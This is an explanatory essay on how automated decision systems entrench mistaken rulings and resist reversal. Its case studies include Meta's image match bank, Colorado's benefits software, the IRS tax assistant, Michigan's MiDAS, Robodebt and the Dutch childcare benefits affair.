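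Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 20%. It believes seasonal workers default 30% of the time, when the true rate is 10%. It refuses them all, collects no repayment records, and so never discovers the mistake. If it had instead believed that a group with a 30% default rate was safe, the losses would soon have corrected the error. The bank's data would therefore look increasingly accurate while its wrong refusals continued.

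One remedy is to approve a few refused applicants at random. If the bank lent to 20 seasonal workers, it would expect two defaults. If the true default rate were 30%, the chance of two or fewer would be only about 4%, so even this small trial would cast serious doubt on the bank's estimate. If applicants are assigned to loan officers at random, the bank can also use the people lenient officers approve to estimate how similar people refused by strict officers would have fared, though this can't help applicants whom every officer refuses.

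The bias is the opposite of the one in appeals, which can correct a mistaken refusal but rarely a mistaken approval. A lender with both sources of correction is better placed than a lender with only one. A benefits office usually has only appeals, because no later event corresponds to a default. The county could check whether Ana repaid her brother, but cutting her benefit might leave her unable to repay him, and her file would then seem to confirm that the money had never been a loan.

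### Feedback between people and models

The same kind of loop may affect what people believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots learn opinions from their users, repeat them, and then learn them again from users they have influenced.

Their mathematical model has N members, of whom one is an AI system and the rest are people. All of them are trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person gathers fresh evidence in every round and tells the AI system their current estimate. The system pools the estimates and reports the result to everyone. People treat its report as independent evidence even though it already contains their own earlier views, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the system gives to each person's view and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's. If

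(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer and become ever more confident in it. Below that threshold, it reaches the truth.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, each trip from the people to the system and back multiplies the influence of old evidence by 1.21 (100 × 0.11 × 0.11). After 20 trips, that influence has grown about 45-fold. Fresh evidence arrives at a constant rate, too slowly to offset this growth. In the urn model, by contrast, any steady share of fresh decisions eventually outweighs the first ruling.

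The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano held opinions on a contested topic. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, that summarised the group's views. On all four topics tested, the group's opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told each copy how far to trust the authority, and copies of one small model may converge more readily than people do.

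Qiu and colleagues analysed about 740,000 real conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 over a year. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six analyses pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary, because something else may have changed on the same dates.

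The double counting applies directly to rulings, as when an official treats the county's forty-one linked cases as independent. The simulation and the usage data are much less relevant, since neither involves anyone deciding a case. A chatbot has to persuade its users before a belief can spread, but a ruling takes effect whether or not people agree with it. The program could go on deducting $200 a month even if Ana and every caseworker in the office were certain that the county was wrong.

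## Records of deployed systems: an image bank and a benefits program

Meta, which owns Facebook, kept a cartoon on a list of images for automatic deletion even though its reviewers had decided 210 times that the cartoon broke no rule. A researcher who plants an error in a test system knows where it is and can remove it, but in a large organisation the people who notice a mistake often can't correct it, and those who could may never hear about it.

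### One cartoon and its copies

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police, but showed three officers kicking and beating someone on the ground, with the words "Baton and Kick". Facebook's software deleted the comment in January 2022. It had been viewed three times, and nobody had complained about it.

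The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts and can overrule them. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) traces the deletion to a human reviewer, who had mistakenly put the image in a *match bank* for criminal organisations. A match bank stores digital fingerprints of pictures and videos so that software can find copies. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a civil-liberties group that sent the Board a comment on the case, explains the usual process:

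1. Someone picks an image that the platform wants to find.
2. A program converts the image into a string of characters, called a hash.
3. The program does the same with other images on the platform.
4. If two hashes match, the images are almost certainly the same, and the system acts.

Meta probably uses a type of hash that still matches after small changes to an image, such as a watermark or a rotation, but not after larger ones, such as new text across the picture. Nobody can tell from a match why someone posted the image. This matters little for pictures of child sexual abuse, which are illegal almost everywhere regardless of purpose, but a great deal for a photograph of a massacre, which a journalist and an admirer of the killers might both post.

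Meta can set a bank to delete matching posts, cover them with a warning or leave them alone. It can apply the bank only to new uploads or also to posts already on the site. The second setting would explain how the software deleted such an old comment.

The reviewer's judgement became a rule when the image entered the bank. A mistake about one post normally removes only that post, but this one applied to every copy, old or new. Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters this kind of bank. The Board doesn't explain how the cartoon got past that check.

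Requiring two votes protects plainly harmless pictures better than borderline ones. Suppose two reviewers judge independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly voting to ban a plainly harmless picture. Both will do so only 0.25% of the time. But if each has a 60% chance of voting to ban a borderline picture, it has a 36% chance of entering the bank. Once it is there, the software will delete every copy, regardless of how uncertain the decision was.

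The cartoon was probably not a borderline case. Reviewers who saw it on appeal nearly always cleared it, and Meta conceded that it broke none of the company's rules. A person also made the original judgement, and the software only copied it. The case is good evidence of how fast an image bank can spread a ruling and how long that ruling can persist despite corrections, but not of how software handles a doubtful case.

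### Why successful appeals did not correct the bank

Users appealed 215 of the deletions and won 210 times (98%). Each appeal decided only whether to restore one post. When the user won, the post came back, but the hash stayed in the bank and could still match later copies. In the urn model's terms, people made 215 new decisions, and none of them was added to the library.

The user whose case reached the Board had lost the first appeal. A reviewer upheld the deletion but gave a different reason, that the cartoon broke the rule on violence and incitement. Meta later said both decisions were wrong. The Board doesn't say what influenced the reviewer, but Meta's banks can supply guidance to reviewers of a banked image. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that moderators may judge a post more harshly if they know it matches material already on record as a violation. If so, an appeal is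 not fully independent of the original ruling.

The number of removals and successful appeals also triggered an alert to a Meta engineering team around the time of the deletion. The image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for re-reviewing the image.

The repair was quick and unusually complete once it began. Meta restored the user's comment about a month after deleting it, reversed all the other deletions of the cartoon, and lifted the resulting penalties. The invented county would find this much harder, because it has nothing like a hash to identify everyone whose benefits it cut under its ruling on family loans.

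The number of deletions is still secret. Meta counted them but barred the Board from publishing the figure, saying that it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. There were about 4,300 deletions if one in twenty affected users appealed, and about 21,500 if one in a hundred did. Without the figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the harm the appeals system addressed.

### What Meta changed and what it refused

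The Board made three recommendations, and Meta answered them in November 2022. The statuses below come from Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table the company last updated on June 5, 2026.

| What the Board asked for | Meta's answer | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examine banked images that many users successfully appeal | Agreed in part | Complete |
| Limit the time between flagging a banked image and removing it, if harmless | Agreed in part | In progress |
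| Publish error rates for each policy | Refused | No further updates |

According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, more teams were to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses matching for a group of images after a few successful appeals, if a large enough share of appeals succeed. Staff then review the images again. Meta was also testing a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to look for patterns in the causes of wrong matches. Meta said it would introduce these tools gradually because no single team runs all the banks.

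Meta's time limits also differ from bank to bank. For some established banks, staff pick out items with a high rate of appeal within 48 hours, so that reviewers can consider removing them.

Meta doesn't say how many successful appeals it takes to trip the circuit breaker, but a breaker set at ten would have paused the match on the cartoon with 200 successful appeals still to come. A breaker would help less with a borderline picture. If reviewers are evenly divided, about half the appeals fail, and the success rate may never be high enough to trip it. The breaker also can't trip until enough people appeal. If 2% of affected users appeal and nearly all of them win, the software deletes about 500 posts before the tenth success.

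The breaker would also miss harmful images that a reviewer had wrongly cleared, since nobody appeals a mistaken approval. Meta moves cleared images into "ignore" banks, which protect copies from deletion. Other users might report those copies, but the breaker that Meta describes counts only appeals.

Meta refused to publish error rates, arguing that figures for match banks alone would mislead people because a later step in moderation may correct an earlier error. Later corrections do matter to the final error rate, but they are a weak reason to withhold the figures altogether, since Meta could publish the rates before and after appeal. In the cartoon case, the later steps also left the bank's error in place.

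Meta's report on its work in the second half of 2025 lists the recommendation on time limits as complete, but the later table lists it as still in progress. "Complete" can also mean that Meta has done part of what the Board asked and will report no more. Meta has done at least some of the work. In a 2025 case about banned symbols, the Board asked for a tool to detect spikes in wrongful deletions, like the one Meta had built after the cartoon case. Meta replied that it would keep using its existing system to flag banks that may be producing false matches, and that it was still assessing whether to build the new tool.

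### Banks that several companies share

Several technology companies also share a database of hashes through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. In 2021 the database held 2.3 million hashes, covering about 320,000 distinct images and videos. It is limited to footage from certain live-streamed attacks and material connected to people and groups on a United Nations sanctions list, so the Colombian cartoon would probably not have qualified.

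Each member company is a dependent system, so a wrong entry could lead to deletions on several platforms at once. Winning an appeal on one platform would not necessarily correct the shared entry or the other companies' copies. The Center for Democracy & Technology gives no example of this. It couldn't tell whether Meta kept the shared hashes in its own bank or in a separate one, which an outsider would need to know to trace a mistake from one company to another.

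Matching technology can wrongly flag a very large amount of content even when no one has misjudged an image. In early 2022, Meta reported restoring more than 413,000 pieces of content that a bug in its matching technology had flagged by mistake. An image wrongly added to a bank is matched just as quickly and widely.

### Colorado's benefits program

Facebook's software accurately copied a bad decision, whereas programmers in Colorado changed good rules as they wrote them into code. The Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in 2004, helps decide who gets food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state had tried it for only twenty days in a few counties before using it statewide.

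Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) reports that programmers put more than 900 wrong rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007, and that the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. One newspaper article Citron cites put the errors at up to 11,000 a month, which would be at most about 350,000 over the whole period. The table lists five of the rules.

| What the program did | What the law required | Corrected |
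|---|---|---|
| Refused Medicaid to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | No such condition | February 2005 |
| Ignored phone bills when working out food stamps | Count them as an expense | April 2005 |
| Gave food stamps to students who worked too few hours | At least 20 hours of work a week | July 2005 |
| Cut off food stamps because of a drug conviction | Allow them, unless a court had found misuse of food stamps | February 2007 |
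| Applied income and asset limits to Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer | No such limits | March 2007 |

Citron describes several ways a rule can change when it is turned into code. Programmers may misread it, which the consulting firm Deloitte identified in a 2005 review as one cause of Colorado's errors. They may also prefer questions with two possible answers. For example, US law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Officials can also cause errors if staff have developed an informal way of handling an unclear rule and someone then automates that practice.

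An online form can change a rule without any error in the calculation. In 2005, Florida's benefits application had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, although state law allowed such applications. Caseworkers couldn't bypass the gap because the form was the only way to apply. The drop-down menu for food stamps in New York City's system omitted certain battered immigrants, and a federal court ordered the city to fix it. The invented county's form similarly has no box for a duty to repay.

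In most of the Colorado errors that Citron lists, the code contradicted settled law rather than resolving a borderline question. The figure of 900 therefore measures how badly a state can translate settled rules into code. Nobody has counted how many of the 900 rules began as close calls.

The program included a question for caseworkers about whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", although no state or federal policy required them to find out. Citron gives a hypothetical example in which a woman of sixty loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Under federal law, someone who stays temporarily in another person's home can count as homeless for up to 90 days, but the program classifies her as not homeless. The cause might be the way a caseworker recorded the stay, a coded rule against people who stay with relatives, or the answer about begging.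 No one can tell which, because the actual program kept no record of its steps.

### Why hearings caught so little

Claimants who lose benefits can ask for a hearing. Citron gives four reasons why these hearings often don't offer the chance they should to find a bad rule.

- The notices were poor. Some gave no reason beyond "Eligibility Denied", and one family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months.
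- The program had no audit trail, meaning a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Its designers could have included one.
- Hearing officers tend to trust computers. The law can disqualify an officer who has a personal interest in a case, but not one who assumes that software is right.
- Expert evidence about the code costs too much. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the cost of an extra procedure against its value to the person concerned, and few individual claims are worth an expert's fee.

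Citron argues that this last calculation leaves out most of the benefit, because correcting a coded rule helps every later claimant at almost no extra cost. Suppose an expert charges $40,000 to find a faulty rule that has cost one claimant $1,500. The fee is hard to justify for that claim alone, but if the rule costs 400 people the same amount, they lose $600,000 in total.

Citron gives reasons to expect hearings to fail, but doesn't count how many Coloradans had hearings or how often they won. Some of the research on people's trust in automation comes from other settings, such as aviation.

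Colorado's caseworkers also seem to have been less trusting than the theory predicts. They reviewed the program's decisions before making them final, and many knew it was wrong. To get the right result, they entered fictitious data, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the program's faults. In May 2005, the press reported the error affecting cancer patients, almost two years before programmers corrected it. In these cases, people noticed the errors but had difficulty getting the code changed.

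The workarounds may have created another problem, because a false entry that produces the right benefit this month stays in the claimant's file, where a later official or program may treat it as true. An office that reran its old decisions from the stored data to correct them would therefore get some of them wrong.

### Two decades of repairs

A Colorado state audit in 2006 found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. Some errors favoured claimants, and the federal government, which paid for the food stamps, sought repayment. Colorado repaid $9.4 million in 2008, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). A funder that checks what it pays for can get wrong approvals corrected, as appeals do for wrong refusals.

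Reports from the past two years deal mainly with letters, delays and contracts. They give no new count of wrong rules, so the program's current rules can't be compared with those of 2007.

*Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System*, a December 2025 fact sheet from the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, summarises two state audits. The audits found problems with accuracy, completeness or clarity in 67% of letters to Medicaid clients in late 2019 and 90% in early 2023. The second audit also found that more than 85% of people who lost or were refused benefits for not providing information had never been told what information the state wanted. The Center is an anti-poverty group that has sued the state over the system, but these findings come from the auditors. An unclear letter makes a wrong decision harder to contest, as the early notices did, though it doesn't mean that the decision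 was wrong.

Deloitte has maintained the program since 2018, for $30 million to $50 million a year. Its contract gives it full payment even when it misses a performance target, if it can blame a "pre-existing condition" in the system. Deloitte was responsible for identifying those conditions in 2018. The payment term is understandable for a company taking over someone else's code, but it weakens the company's incentive to remove old faults.

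In 2024, a state agency reported a backlog of 57 projects. Deloitte expected them to take between 175,500 and 250,000 hours over two years, equivalent to roughly 50 to 70 people working full time. A fault keeps affecting claimants until it is fixed. One error left a woman without coverage for at least two months of a high-risk pregnancy.

Colorado has decided to replace the whole system. Independent assessments between April and July 2025 found "spaghetti code", with so many connections between its parts that even small changes were risky and expensive. Quick fixes had piled up over the years. A new federal law required changes to food stamps and Medicaid by December 2026, and making them in the old system would have cost about $60 million. The state estimated that a new system would cost $140 million to $190 million over three to four years, and concluded that starting again was safer than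 repairing the old code and no more expensive.

In Colorado, delay raised the cost of reversal even if no new office connected to the rule, because much of the dependence was inside the program, where each repair had to fit around earlier ones. This suggests that the county's ten-year example, in which the cost rises by a fixed amount each time an outside office connects, is too simple.

The state is also changing who makes the decisions. It had planned to spend $10 million on 29 project managers to write documents for choosing the next supplier, whose contract would start when Deloitte's ends in June 2027. Instead, it set aside $4.5 million for 14 technologists, including engineers and researchers who study how people use the system. Early tests suggest that the new design could cut errors by 25%. The cost figures are early estimates. The Georgetown account relies on interviews and correspondence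 with senior officials, some of whom presumably supported the plan.

Rebuilding gives Colorado a chance to reconsider old rules. If programmers work from the law and current policy, somebody has to decide again what each rule means. But if they save time by making the new program match the old one's results, they will copy its mistakes along with its settled answers.

### A tax assistant that leaves the hard question to the user

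The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, has an online tool called the Interactive Tax Assistant. According to Cauble (2026), a taxpayer picks a topic and answers a series of questions, and the tool then displays an answer. The answer is advice and doesn't determine anyone's tax bill, but the tool shows another way an unclear case can come to look clear.

Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, uses an example from the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky to illustrate guidance that is too favourable to the taxpayer. A recent graduate who has just started work at a large company wants to know whether the cost of a business degree would be tax deductible. The tool includes the question, "Were the expenses attributable to a trade or business?" The graduate has a job, so the natural answer is yes.

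The difficult part is deciding what "trade or business" means in law, and users, the people least likely to know, have to do this themselves. They can only answer yes or no, so a user who thinks "I have a job, but I'm not sure the degree counts" can't record that doubt, and no later step reflects it. Two people with identical circumstances could read the phrase differently and receive opposite answers, with no sign to either that the question was hard.

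In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) call this style of official advice "simplexity", meaning clear and simple explanations of the law that don't mention its complexity, when the government has not made the law itself any simpler. Blank and Osofsky (2023) distinguish the assistant's answers that are consistent with tax law from those that simplify it in the taxpayer's favour. Even a favourable simplification can hurt taxpayers who rely on it, because they have few legal remedies when informal guidance misleads them.

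The person who wrote the question decided for every user which distinctions to ask about and which to leave out. An agency could look for borderline cases by giving a hundred people the same written description and comparing their answers to each question. If 60 click yes and 40 click no, the question needs an explanation, a follow-up or a route to a member of staff. Repeating the same clicks won't expose these cases, since the tool should give the same answer each time.

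The graduate is hypothetical, so the example shows how the tool can mislead someone but not how many taxpayers it has misled. *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) draws on a five-year study of such tools across the federal government, so the problem is less likely to be limited to one badly worded question.

### How these errors came to light

The Colombian user was persistent and lucky. The Board chose the case because it concerned art about police violence during protests, an important public issue in Latin America. A picture of a garden added to the bank by mistake would have been much less likely to reach the Board, however many copies the software deleted.

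Lawsuits, newspapers, auditors and federal demands for repayment all put pressure on Colorado, and lawsuits later put pressure on Michigan over its automated search for benefit fraud. Citron's count of more than 900 wrong rules comes from the notes for software updates, so it includes only errors that somebody had found. Citron suspects that less dramatic errors are more likely to stay hidden.

Borderline rulings are especially easy to miss. A cancer patient who loses Medicaid in violation of federal law has a clear complaint, and a journalist can explain it in a sentence. Ana could say only that the county might reasonably have decided the other way. Even a lawyer who examined her file might conclude that nothing had gone wrong. The shortage of documented cases like hers could mean that they are rare, or that they seldom produce the obvious injustice that leads to an investigation. To find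 out which, someone would have to re-decide a random sample of old cases without seeing the original rulings.

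## Histories of reversal in public benefits

In August 2015, the director of Michigan's unemployment agency had staff switch off a feature that accused claimants of fraud without human involvement. The agency then spent two years re-examining its old findings. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement with victims in January 2024, and the software stayed in use until November 2026. Colorado mainly had to replace bad code, but Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands also had to repair decisions that officials had already enforced, which took far longer than stopping new ones.

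### How MiDAS inferred fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went live in October 2013, when the agency needed money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, from December 2020, describes how the program worked:

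1. It compared what claimants had reported with wage records from employers.
2. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire by post or through an online account.
3. Claimants had 14 days to answer on paper or 10 days online. If they missed the deadline, the program recorded that they had deliberately misled the agency.
4. If they did answer, certain multiple-choice options led to the same finding, even when the claimant denied meaning to deceive anyone.
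5. The program then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it seized tax refunds. The agency could also take money from wages.

Some of the mismatches were false. *The Reversal Gap* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on undoing automated decisions, explains that employers reported wages by the quarter and the program spread them evenly across the weeks. Suppose someone earned $2,600 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and truthfully reported no pay for the other nine weeks. The program would assign $200 to each week, so the claimant would seem to have hidden $1,800.

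Other claimants had in fact been overpaid. Whether they had lied or made a mistake was a matter of judgement that MiDAS wasn't programmed to make, and the agency's rules settled it by default. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, had encouraged the agency to find fraud more often. It thought staff were too reluctant to do so because the penalties seemed harsh, and it suggested cutting questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as that the overpayment was a mistake. But CSG also wanted an examiner to review each decision the program recommended and the form to make clear that claimants had to answer, and the agency did neither.

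### How often the findings were wrong

The 93% error rate that news reports often give for MiDAS comes from a partial review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the program flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state had checked only some of them. Zinner puts the number checked at about 22,000.

A later review covered every case in which a claimant received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

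| How the agency had reached its finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

Investigators did better than the program alone, but the agency still reversed nearly half of the findings they handled. One likely reason is that staff applied the same rules as the program. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the table doesn't measure how much the investigators helped.

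In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. A reversal therefore removed the accusation and the penalty, but the claimant might still owe the overpayment.

Appeals resolved another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. The notices help explain why so few people appealed. Each person received two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and neither mentioned that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. Many people learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal.

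### From the halt to the last payment

Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer and former director, testified that he advised against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Government Technology, citing agency records, reports that officials should have known about the data problem more than a year before the halt.

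The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, ended automated fraud findings after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often, but she didn't accept that the practice had been illegal. When a federal official warned her in September 2015 that a computer was not allowed to make such findings, she replied that her staff could find no rule against it.

Her order stopped new accusations but left the old ones in force. Between May 2014 and July 2016, the agency took $5,983.71 in tax refunds and wages from Kristen Mendyk, one of the people who later sued. The taking continued until nearly a year after the halt. The agency charged another plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. In January 2017, it asked a bankruptcy court not to cancel Cahoo's debt, arguing that she had committed fraud. About a month later, it issued a new decision on whether she had committed fraud.

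The agency's collections and bankruptcy units both relied on the fraud findings, and neither could correct them. The head of overpayment collections had no power to stop collection. The bankruptcy unit had no procedure for checking whether a finding was valid before sending a file to the state's lawyers.

MiDAS ran for 22 months and produced about 67,700 fraud cases, so each month of delay added roughly 3,000 cases that someone would have to re-examine.

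Claimants had already taken the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to federal court. In a settlement announced in February 2017, the agency agreed to review its findings, suspend collection under the automated system and notify people by post as well as email. According to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), much of the settlement codified changes made since 2015. The state later banned fraud findings based only on mismatches found by a computer. By August 2017, the agency had finished its review and was refunding $20.8 million. The state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, WKAR (2017) reports.

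A second lawsuit, begun in 2015, sought damages as well as refunds. One plaintiff, Grant Bauserman, had already received all his money back after the agency declared its own findings "null and void". The state argued that people in his position had other remedies and couldn't sue it for violating their constitutional rights. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), seven years after the suit began. The majority held that people can seek damages for such violations unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. Two of the dissenters thought only the legislature could create a right to damages.

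The state agreed to pay $20 million three months later, but most of the people MiDAS had accused couldn't claim a share. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that of roughly 40,000 people affected, 8,205 were eligible and 3,206 claimed. An earlier ruling had required people to sue within six months of first losing money, which excluded the people MiDAS harmed first, those whose first loss came before March 9, 2015.

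Every claimant who qualified received more than the state had seized. About $13.2 million was left after lawyers' fees and other costs, or roughly $4,100 per claimant. That total included 969 additional payments, averaging $4,131, to claimants who had suffered hardship such as bankruptcy or eviction.

Compensation could not undo some of the damage. *Technology and Public Law*, a book chapter on automation in government, reports that about 1,100 people filed for bankruptcy because of false accusations, and that the bankruptcies stayed on their credit records for seven years. A lawyer for some of the victims told Michigan Public (2017) that people had lost their homes or pleaded guilty to crimes they hadn't committed, though nobody seems to have counted either group.

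The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency kept using MiDAS after its worst rule ended, with staff now checking fraud findings. The agency said that during the pandemic, MiDAS could decide fraud on federally funded emergency claims only for a few kinds of issue, such as undeclared pay, because nobody had programmed it to handle the issues unique to those claims (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2023). In 2022, the agency chose Deloitte to build a replacement, which it expected to be fully working in 2025. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that the replacement went live on November 9, 2026. The new system is meant to automate routine claims and give staff more time for unusual ones.

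### Is reversal usually this hard?

Dedyaev (2026) argues in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that Michigan fits a wider pattern. The article compares six American welfare systems using process tracing, which involves reconstructing a sequence of events from documents and checking whether it contains the evidence that a theory predicts.

Dedyaev coded each system at two or three points in its history on six features:

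- whether its actual function matched its declared one;
- how well appeals worked;
- how firmly the law tied people's entitlements to it;
- where human oversight came in;
- what the agency counted as success;
- who bore the cost when it wrongly flagged someone.

Appeals, for example, scored 0 if they existed in the rules but not in practice, and 3 if they worked and the state paid for its errors. The 52 documents yielded 84 codes. A system leans towards "support" if the state pays for mistakes and towards "control" if the recipient does.

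Three systems, including MiDAS, moved towards control or became more firmly fixed there without anyone outside forcing them. New York's labour department introduced fraud detection as an emergency measure in 2020 and then made it permanent. The department says it prevented more than $36 billion in fraud, but it couldn't document the figure when state auditors asked. Illinois wrote automatic assignment to health plans into law and extended it to about 80% of its Medicaid recipients. The state assigns a plan to people who don't choose one, and they can't switch after 90 days.

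The other three didn't drift towards control:

- Los Angeles County predicts who is likely to become homeless and offers them help. A false alarm means that someone gets help they didn't need. The system can't impose a penalty, people make the decisions, no law ties benefits to the score, and outside researchers evaluate the results.
- Washington State uses predictions to help young people who are leaving foster care. The legislature strengthened that purpose twice, in 2018 and 2022, through ordinary laws.
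- Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores reports of possible child neglect or abuse. Nine years of evaluations, press investigations and federal scrutiny did not change any of its six codes. That stability preserved its faults too, including the lack of an appeal.

Dedyaev calls the mechanism a ratchet. An agency can count the money it saves and the fraud it detects in time for the next budget, but crises that never happened are much harder to count. Everyday politics therefore favors control, and path dependence makes the change hard to undo. In this account, reversing it takes a court, a new law or a public scandal.

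The evidence for this is thin. Dedyaev chose each case because it showed a particular part of the mechanism, so we can't use the sample to estimate how common drift is. Only MiDAS went through a forced reversal, so the claim about reversal costs depends on one case. Conflicts also leave more documents than quiet changes do. Dedyaev did all the coding alone. Publishing the codebook helps others check it, but without a second coder, nobody knows how often two people would agree.

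The article's codes for Michigan are also open to question. The court record suggests that the agency chose MiDAS's harsh defaults before launch, but the article codes the system as leaning towards support at first and drifting later. The director ended automated findings after 22 months, when a lawsuit and bad press had already begun. The article says that turning the system off took nine years, but that figure is mostly the time it took to compensate people. In testing whether crises cause drift, the article describes MiDAS as a product of the pandemic, even though its own table dates the system to 2013.

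I would put more weight on the cases that didn't drift.

The Los Angeles and Washington examples suggest that a practical question for any new system is who pays for its mistakes. If the state pays, a mistake costs public money but leaves no debts to cancel or accusations to withdraw.

### Australia and the Netherlands

The Australian scheme nicknamed Robodebt repeated MiDAS's arithmetic error on a larger scale. It averaged people's yearly income across fortnights and demanded repayment if the average didn't match what they had reported. *Technology and Public Law* reports that more than 600,000 people had incorrect or inflated debts.

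A Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised against averaging in late 2014, before the scheme began. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal rejected debts based on averaging, but each decision helped only the person who had appealed. The agency neither challenged those decisions in court nor changed its rule, much as Meta restored individual posts but left the cartoon in its image bank. The agency stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, days before the Federal Court declared one woman's debt unlawful.

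The government promised refunds six months later, but compensation took much longer. A first settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and the court set that settlement aside and approved another in June 2026, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). About 125,000 people will share a further A$475 million, SBS reports, or A$3,800 each on average. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who didn't register by March 6, 2026 gets none of this money. The New Daily (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion.

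Even paying the compensation required new legislation, because the benefits system could otherwise have counted it as income and cut some victims' benefits, according to the Australian Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Parliament passed a bill in September 2026, a week after its introduction, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The department expects compensation payments to start before the end of the year.

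The Dutch childcare benefits affair began with a harsh reading of the law, under which the tax authority reclaimed a family's entire childcare allowance, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a fault as small as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. From 2013 to 2020, the authority also used a risk-scoring program, which took nationality into account, to choose applications for closer checks. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years. In October 2019, it reversed its position and held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount.

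The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in August 2017. The government resigned in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The state offered each victim at least €30,000, which was quicker than calculating individual losses, but many parents had lost more and needed a separate assessment. In 2020, the government set aside €500 million for redress, but later estimates of the cost exceeded €7 billion.

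| | Michigan: MiDAS | Australia: Robodebt | Netherlands: childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 40,000 | More than 600,000 | About 40,000 parents recognised as victims by 2025 |
| Warning to halt | More than a year | About five years from the legal advice | Two years from the Ombudsman's report |
| Halt to repair | Two years to finish the review; over eight to approve compensation | Six months to promise refunds; about seven years to the latest payments | Over a year to the €30,000 offer; individual claims still open in 2025 |
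| Cost | About $41 million in refunds and settlement | More than A$2.4 billion | More than €7 billion |
| Not restored | Homes, credit records, guilty pleas | Health, and the lives of people who killed themselves | Careers, marriages and years spent in debt |

The costs aren't directly comparable because the Michigan figure leaves out staff time and the state's own legal costs, while the Dutch figure includes the cost of running a large compensation agency. The dates of the first warnings come from documents that became public, so there may have been earlier warnings.

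Most of the harm in these cases came from general rules that were wrong or unlawful, not from a single borderline decision that became a rule. The cases are good evidence of what it takes to reverse a rule, but weaker evidence of how rules form. The Dutch affair is closest to the invented county's problem because the courts eventually decided that the law allowed a milder reading. But officials and judges, not software, had entrenched the harsh one. MiDAS is also relevant because its default on intent replaced individual judgements with one answer for everybody.

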